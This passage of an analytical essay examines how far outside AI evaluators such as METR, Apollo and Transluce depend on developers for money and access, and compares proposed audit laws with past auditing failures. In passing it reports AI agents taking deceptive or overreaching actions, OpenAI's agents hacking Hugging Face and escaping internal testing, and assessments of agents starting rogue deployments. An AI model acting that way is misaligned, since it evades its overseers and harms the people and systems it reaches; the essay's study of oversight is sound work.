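These ties are likely to get stronger. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market listing ever. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before the listing, Berger estimated that Anthropic's and OpenAI's wealth could fund about $40 billion a year in new giving, assuming that both companies went public and donors spent a tenth of their assets annually. That figure covers all causes, and most of the money won't go to evaluation, but just 0.2% of it would be $80 million a year, more than METR raised in its record six months.

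Anthropic is also setting up a wholly owned fund that could make large donations to nonprofits. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, and may get another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. An evaluator that accepted the fund's money would in effect be taking Anthropic's. METR's rules don't allow that, but many other AI safety nonprofits have no published policy even on gifts from developers' employees.

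Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is too strong as a description of the present, since Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook and METR has many donors from outside the AI industry, but it is more convincing as a forecast. If evaluators expand on gifts of AI shares, a crash would reduce their income just as developers were also looking for spending to cut. An evaluator funded by both share gifts and developers would then be less safe than it looked, as were fact-checkers funded by both platforms and American aid.

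AI safety has already lost a large donor in a crash. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with a fund that made grants from its founder's wealth. The newsletter estimates that this cost AI safety roughly $32 million a year. Grantees didn't get money they had been promised, and some had to return grants they had already received. Gifts from Anthropic's staff should be safer in that respect, because their shares are in a company with real revenue and creditors would have no fraud to base a claim on. But donors could still stop giving if their shares lost most of their value.

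### The price of competing for staff

Developers also raise evaluators' costs by competing with them for researchers. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". The news digest 0dev's *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries* puts the top of METR's range at $503,000 and reports that METR still couldn't recruit enough people. About three-quarters of the fact-checking organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had an entire annual budget below $500,000, less than that top salary.

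At the top salary, METR's $71 million would pay 141 researchers for one year, before any spending on benefits, computing or support staff. METR has said that fundraising partly limits its recruiting, and in its June report it credited donors for a recent round of hires. Money seems to buy capacity, but the developers influence how much, because each time they raise pay, evaluators have to raise more money just to keep their staff.

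AI developers try to hire evaluators' researchers at several times the salary, which makes it harder for evaluators to cut costs. Meta wasn't recruiting fact-checkers' reporters in this way. A fact-checking organization that loses income may be able to keep staff on lower pay because they care about the work and have few better offers, but an evaluator that cuts pay may lose its best researchers to the companies it examines. A crash in AI shares would ease the problem slightly, because developers would presumably hire less, though salaries tend to fall more slowly than share prices.

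### How the concentration compares with the fact-checkers'

About half of the fact-checkers in Meta's programme got at least 50% of their 2024 income from Meta, and about one in ten got at least 95%. Epoch's listed donations make it look as dependent on one funder as that top tenth, though its contracts must make it less so. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, got nearly half its operating revenue from Coefficient's predecessor in 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter. METR's long list of donors suggests that its funding is much less concentrated than that of either Epoch or the Center.

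Evaluators tend to get their money in larger amounts and further in advance than fact-checkers do, which can help them survive when a funder stops. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. A fact-checker that lost 99.8% of its revenue in a year would almost certainly close, but Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for more than two years at that rate. In November 2025 it got $36 million from Coefficient, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI brought it in to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

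Redwood's bad year seems to show that an organization can survive irregular funding if the grants are large enough, though the newsletter presents it as a sign of fragility. Part of the drop may also reflect accounting, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it. But Redwood's recovery depended on the same funder choosing to return. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, asked Coefficient for $1 million and didn't get it. He described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

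Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is probably true, and fact-checkers could say much the same about Meta's money. Hiring permanent staff with philanthropic money carries the same risk, but at $500,000 per person a mistake would cost more.

The part of premise 3 about money is therefore true of some evaluators, but the funder they depend on most is usually a foundation, not a developer. If every AI company stopped paying evaluators, METR would lose its free tokens but none of its cash income. Epoch would lose some contracts but keep its grants. Specialist firms that sell testing to developers would fare much worse. For the nonprofits, the closest parallel in the fact-checkers' experience is the end of American foreign aid, when a donor with no stake in any particular finding stopped giving for reasons unrelated to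 the quality of the work.

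## Dependence on AI companies for access

METR could still pay its staff if every AI company stopped dealing with it, but much of its work would stop. METR's list of updates has 14 entries for 2026 up to early November. Eight describe tests of a particular company's models or safeguards, or reviews of its risk reports, which METR did with that company's cooperation. The other six are essays, Senate testimony and notices about METR itself.

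### The terms of METR's pilot

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

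Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored the models. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

No company could veto that report. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication, but only as a notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, under which METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

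A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the disclosures. It could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both its decision to offer a silent exit option and how readily it contested redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

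### Which terms create fragility and which create bias

The main effect of letting companies leave silently was to make METR's access fragile. If a company had left, METR would have lost access to its models and information and could not have replaced them with any amount of money.

Letting companies leave silently can also mislead readers even if METR is honest. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and that half of those 20 leave after reading METR's private report while the rest of the 100 stay. The public report would then show a serious problem at 10 of 90 companies, or 11%, when the true rate was 20%. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but a silent exit is designed to leave none, so readers can't tell whether the pilot began with four companies or five.

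METR's reluctance to contest redactions resembles the bias that payment can create, although no payment was involved. It conceded some points to keep the companies' cooperation, much as another evaluator might to keep a contract. The redactions themselves are a separate problem because they limit what readers can check, and under these terms even an evaluator with no fear of losing access would have had to accept them.

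The unflattering claims are harder to classify, because a careful evaluator drops any claim that it can't defend and doesn't need, whoever the claim is about. To judge METR's omissions, outsiders would need to know whether it would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a company, and they can't know that. But METR mentioned the omissions while discussing its working relationships, which suggests that it thought the two were connected.

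Avoiding comparisons between the companies probably harmed the public more. A regulator or customer would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards, but a company that expected to come last would have had a good reason to leave. METR was softening its report because the companies could leave, so the fragility of the arrangement was producing the bias. Requiring any company that leaves to do so publicly would reduce both the fragility and the bias.

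Despite this bias, METR still reported that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" (its wording to donors) and that the companies' monitoring varied in quality.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees got company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The scope includes Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices.

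Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's reports. According to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR takes no payment for the work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

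METR's access to Anthropic is broad but much less secure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing" access in September and said the company was "unilaterally committing" to it. The passage of his pledge that SE Gyges quotes contains no end date or notice period. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR could presumably leave too, and a public resignation would embarrass Anthropic, but METR would also lose its access to the company.

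METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of what such access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

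METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate commercial reason, and a reasonable safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

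Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this matters more for AI than it might elsewhere. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could simply verify. People can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the receipts because accountants largely agree on how to read them. AI risk research is too young to have that agreement, so other researchers need to see the evidence itself and debate it.

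The November assessment wasn't a clean test of the terms announced in October. METR had started work two months before the announcement, and for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it later described. The next assessment should give a better idea of how much difference those categories make.

METR also published a partial disagreement with Anthropic on the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with keeping its access to Anthropic would probably have left out the second point.

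### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with more organisations, but each has a narrower job. Mowshowitz quotes the scope of several of them from OpenAI's announcement.

| Assessor | Length and scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, testing or internal use | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
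| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward), with a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of monitoring | METR's own findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
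| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR and Transluce work unpaid, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right given its main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is mildly reassuring, because hoping to sell itself to OpenAI would have given Goodfire a stronger motive to please it than any fee could.

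OpenAI can end Apollo's and Transluce's access without breaking its agreements with them, by letting those agreements expire. The terms that Transluce published have no clause on how either side could end the pilot early. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report before it knows how much access it will get for the second. Refusing access would be awkward for OpenAI, which has publicly agreed to the plan, but Transluce could still lose it.

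Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it hears from OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a safeguard often fails, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because informal remarks may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true remark out of the report when Apollo can't find other evidence for it.

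NPR also reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

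Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Still, its terms include some useful protections. It can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive Transluce's full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

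### What the September paper recommends

Charnock, Williams and colleagues wrote their paper on embedded assessments after the two chief executives made their promises but before either company announced its terms. Five of the paper's eight authors work at GovAI, an AI policy research group. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a temporary measure.

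Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. A developer could refuse a request for more access only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the evaluator. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control, and say whether any redactions were material to their conclusions. A senior employee at the developer would be accountable for the response, and the developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

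Anthropic's arrangement comes fairly close to this on duration and access. OpenAI's fixed-term pilots with Apollo and Transluce are much further from it.

An earlier investigation illustrates why evaluators should agree on terms in advance. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A standing agreement might have settled what they could access before the incident, and a team already inside OpenAI would have been familiar with the company's systems.

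Continuous access can weaken evaluators' independence, a drawback bank supervisors would recognise. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things the company's way, and they have more to lose if it asks them to leave. Rotating evaluators would help with the first problem, but only secure terms would help with the second.

### What companies gain and what they can reasonably protect

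Companies have their own reasons to keep letting evaluators in. When a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, the company learned about several vulnerabilities before they could lead to an incident. Competition may also help. Altman made his promise after Amodei made his, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded assessments. A developer that expelled its evaluators while its rivals kept theirs would face questions about why.

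Companies also depend on the evaluators to some extent. Few organisations can do this work, and METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR publicly quit working with either company, that company would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. This gives METR more bargaining power than the fact-checkers had with Meta, which could replace them with unpaid volunteers.

Some limits on access are justified because METR holds confidential information from several competing companies, and attackers have targeted it. In March 2026 they stole a key that METR used to run public models, as METR (2026) disclosed, and in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential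 information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

A developer would be careless to share its secrets without conditions. Charnock and colleagues point out that having evaluators work on site allows stronger physical security than remote testing, because the developer can control what they take away. Security is therefore a better argument for deciding where evaluators work than for refusing them access.

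The amount of access has grown quickly. METR's test at Anthropic in March took one person three weeks. Its assessment there from August to October took about 28 staff-weeks (two and a half people for 11 weeks), and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take about 100 staff-weeks if all six members work full-time. Publication rights have also generally improved. Some earlier reports needed company approval, whereas Anthropic has now promised not to veto any.

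Progress has been uneven, however. METR's May report drew conclusions about the agents that OpenAI was using internally, but six months later Transluce agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. Altman made his promise under pressure, after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the industry, and companies may grant less access once the public is less worried.

### An evaluator with an endowment and no access

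Any plan to make evaluators independent through better funding faces its hardest test with an evaluator that already has all the money it needs. Suppose an evaluator has an endowment of 250m, in any currency, that earns 4% a year after inflation. It can spend 10m a year indefinitely, as much as the imaginary evaluator in the earlier calculation, and it has no payers to lose. Suppose also that no developer has guaranteed it access, and that all of them then refuse to let it in.

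It could still do useful work by testing released models as a customer, investigating incidents that became public, and listening to whistleblowers. It could also run any model whose developer had published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as METR has done. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists since 2023, it produced 12 in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. All three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Testing without permission is practical, but METR has mostly done it where the developer had already given up control of the model.

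The endowed evaluator could also review documents, but its reviews would be less informative because it would have only the public versions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an Anthropic risk report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The evaluator would lose the work that many safety researchers now consider most important. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model. These risks can also depend on the company's own controls, which customers cannot inspect. Apollo was seeking embedded access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports it. The models escaped during OpenAI's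 internal testing, so an outsider who tested only the finished product would have been too late.

An outsider can demonstrate a danger with a single example from a released model, but needs much more access to establish that a danger is limited. METR told its donors that the breadth and depth of access in its pilot let it put bounds on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Without such access, the endowed evaluator could still warn of dangers but could rarely give credible evidence that they are limited.

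AI developers want reassurance from evaluators, which gives an evaluator some leverage in negotiating access. Money can't buy that access, but an evaluator with enough funding to wait could refuse bad terms and publish a list of the companies that had turned it away. One that had promised its donors a report by the spring might accept the same terms.

The opposite case, an evaluator with guaranteed access but no money, is easier to fix. The evaluator would need to find 10m a year, and it could ask foundations, governments or wealthy individuals. METR raised seven times that amount, in dollars, in six months. But only OpenAI can grant access to OpenAI's internal models. On the measure of concentration used earlier, access to any one company's internal systems always scores 1, however many other companies cooperate, because an evaluator working inside Anthropic learns very little about what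 OpenAI's agents are doing.

The access half of premise 3 is therefore true of every evaluator that examines internal systems by agreement, including those that take no company money. It is much less true of those that test released models. Evaluators that examine internal systems need access terms that a company can't end at will. As of late 2026, their main protection is that cutting off their access would embarrass the company.

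## What a legal duty to be audited secures

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). If the law survives, from January 2028 it will give the largest developers a stronger reason than embarrassment to submit to an outside check. Premise 4, that little obliges companies to keep their outside checkers, will then be partly false. But each developer will still choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement with a poor record in other industries.

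### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, and the audit duty starts a year later. The act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

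The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest". An ownership stake presumably counts, so Anthropic probably couldn't hire Goodfire, in which it has invested. It's less clear whether the free tokens that METR gets from developers would count, and the ban doesn't mention an auditor's donors. The Act also doesn't require auditors to be licensed, or limit how long one can serve or how much of its income can come from one client.

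Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. METR and the other evaluators had no such legal right in 2026. But "materials" is a narrow word, and the Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or use the model. The developer can also forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An auditor could argue, probably rightly, that it can't assess a company's internal controls without talking to anyone, but the Act's wording would support a developer that refused interviews.

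Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. State officials get the redacted copy too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. (The Act does exempt any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to hold some.)

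The voluntary arrangement at Anthropic may be better on redactions, because METR can publicly dispute them. An Illinois auditor has no such right, and the developer can impose confidentiality terms that might forbid public disputes.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, and only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Few developers would openly defy a safety law to save the cost of an audit, but one that cared only about money might prefer the fine to a thorough audit, since six auditors on METR's top salary would cost about $3 million a year. The penalties may have a more important effect on the audit itself, because they also apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. An auditor who records a serious breach is therefore giving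 evidence to the attorney general, so the client has a good reason to want a clean report.

The audit covers whether the company did what the Act and its own framework require, not whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. The framework must describe the company's approach to outside testing, and the company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but the Act sets no minimum for outside involvement. Premise 4 therefore remains true of most of the work that METR, Apollo and Transluce do.

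### Weaker duties elsewhere

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois copied most of its definitions and thresholds from these laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of its audit requirement in either one. California and New York ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors but otherwise leave that use up to the developers. An early version of the RAISE Act required yearly audits, but New York's legislators removed the clause in negotiation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois provision as something advocates had failed to get into either earlier law.

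The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with testing more directly. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those whose models could pose systemic risks agree to have independent evaluators test the models. A developer can skip outside testing only if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search.

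The developer chooses the evaluator under the Code as well. The AI Act separately lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and in those cases the developer can't choose the evaluator.

### Whether the Illinois duty will last

The most obvious threat to the audit requirement is pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws. The Trump administration has tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department then joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important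 safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado may have had other reasons, but a state can evidently give up a testing requirement without losing in court.

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated in Congress. It would have pre-empted state laws for three years. After heavy criticism, they introduced a narrower bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, one of which is third-party auditing. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether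 the bill would block SB 315, which Illinois has already passed, and the Foundation for American Innovation also describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 315 as one of the clause's targets.

Losing the Illinois law in this way might leave auditors better off. The bill requires its own yearly audit, in much the same words, and entitles the auditor to access personnel and systems as well as materials. Its penalties run to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for one violation that lasts a year. In November Trahan went further and proposed letting stricter state laws stand. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed, but Democrats will control the new House, so a version that abolishes state audits without replacing them looks less likely than it did in June.

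A legal duty to be audited changes the pattern of financial risk that auditors face, described earlier. Developers can no longer all drop audits because one of them did or because interest in safety has faded. But Congress could repeal the duty in a single vote, releasing every client on the same day. Clients are therefore less likely to leave together, though their departures would be almost perfectly correlated if they did.

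### Why a duty can make payment bias worse

A developer that volunteers for outside testing has a reason to hire a tester known for rigour, because it wants people to believe the result. When an audit is compulsory, the developer also has to satisfy the law, and under the Illinois Act a lenient auditor may do that as well as a strict one. Some companies will still want a credible auditor, but it makes sense for the others to buy the cheapest and most lenient audit that the attorney general will accept. Europe's platform rules had a related weakness, since they didn't stop Meta from paying fact-checkers less.

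American law has required public companies to have outside audits since the 1930s, but companies chose and paid their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid debts and inflated profits. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that fees might reach $100 million a year. They kept it, and Enron went bankrupt that December.

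The consulting fees make it hard to blame the audit fee alone, and they don't rule out bad judgement. The case also bears on fragility. Andersen collapsed in 2002, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice (the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later). Its clients still had to have audits, so they moved to other firms. The legal duty protected the demand for audits but not the auditor, and an AI auditor under SB 315 would be in the same position if its clients preferred a rival.

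Banks that shopped around for credit ratings before 2008 were also partly meeting a legal requirement. Financial rules used ratings to limit which securities many banks, insurers and money-market funds could hold, so issuers needed ratings whatever they thought of the agencies. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. We can't tell from this figure how much was due to bias and how much to error, because the agencies had also badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices.

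An older case from the same industry better isolates the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose, and the gap disappeared. The change wasn't randomised, but its timing fits well with the view that payment biased the ratings, and is hard to explain otherwise.

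### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on audits specifically comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which requires industrial plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, while the state's regulator certified the auditors and received their reports. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

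They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. Under the new system, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that the plant couldn't choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
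- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also took measurements at plants under the old system and found that the usual reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Reported readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit.

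Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another, so the average plant's cut was modest. It is still important to the argument, because it means that honest audits reduced pollution as well as changing what was reported.

Because plants were assigned to the two groups at random, it's very unlikely that the groups already differed. The auditors' characters can't easily explain the result either, since some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one. But every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment. Back-checks alone might have deterred dishonest reporting, even if the plants had gone on paying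 the auditors. Assigning auditors at random might also have been enough, because an auditor gains little by pleasing a plant that can't rehire it. The higher fee may have mattered too, since auditors can't take measurements that the fee doesn't cover.

The bond ratings suggest that payment has some effect of its own. A comparison by Lamoreaux (2016), *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, suggests the same about inspection. The PCAOB is the American body that oversees auditors of public companies, and some foreign governments had refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors in countries that did admit them reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about their clients' survival. All these auditors' clients chose and paid them, so inspection seems to help even where auditee-pays continues. (Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, though.)

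The Gujarat remedy would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and repeat a measurement, but two competent auditors could read the same AI company's records and honestly disagree about whether it had "substantially complied" with a vaguely worded framework. Back-checks would less often prove anything, so a biased auditor would be harder to catch. Illinois has adopted none of the four changes.

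### Remedies that keep the company paying

The ban on fees that depend on results is useful but weak. A plant in Gujarat had no need to make payment conditional on a pass, because the auditor knew the plant could hire someone else the next year. An AI developer can also switch auditors under the Illinois Act, and it doesn't have to explain why. An American public company, by contrast, must disclose the change and any serious disagreement that preceded it. Adding that requirement to the Illinois law would add little burden.

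In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum independence, access and transparency that an outside evaluation should have. When evaluators adopt a common standard, it is harder for a developer to get weaker terms from one by threatening to use another. But adoption is voluntary, and a firm could win business from reluctant developers by staying out. AEF-1 might matter more if courts or officials came to regard it as part of the "best practices" that Illinois auditors must follow, since generally accepted standards for auditing AI safety barely exist yet.

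Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client address the auditor's fear of losing that client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a public-interest client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and eventually requires the firm to resign. Britain uses a 10% limit for such clients. These limits suit an industry with thousands of companies to audit, but frontier AI has perhaps ten. If an auditor has several AI clients that pay equal fees, the limit also caps how much of its income can come from AI audits.

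| AI clients paying equal fees | Most of its income that AI audits can supply, 10% limit | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 7 | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

A firm that did only AI audits would need ten equal clients under the stricter limit and seven under the looser one. A market of ten developers could support only one such firm under either limit, and a monopoly would bring its own problems. The limits therefore favour auditors with plenty of other income, such as a large accounting firm or a nonprofit with big donors. METR could probably meet a 10% limit easily, if it were willing to take a fee.

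Client limits also miss part of the problem. Enron's $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below either limit, but it mattered much more to the Houston partners who ran the account. A rule for AI auditors would need to cover a client's value to the people signing the report as well as to the organisation.

Mandatory rotation also reduces an auditor's fear of losing a client. An auditor that must leave after five years has no contract to protect in its fifth. Andersen had audited Enron for about 16 years. The European Union generally requires public-interest companies to change audit firms after ten years, while American law requires only the lead partner to step aside, after five. In AI, the American version seems more practical, because an organisation that has spent years learning a developer's systems would be hard to replace. But a new lead auditor would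 still know how much the client was worth to the organisation.

Oversight of the auditors looks more promising than any of these, given Lamoreaux's results, and the federal bill takes it further than Illinois does. Developers with revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, both measured over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier as well as a yearly auditor. The verifier would judge whether their safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois audit doesn't do. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. To get a licence, it would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were actually independent.

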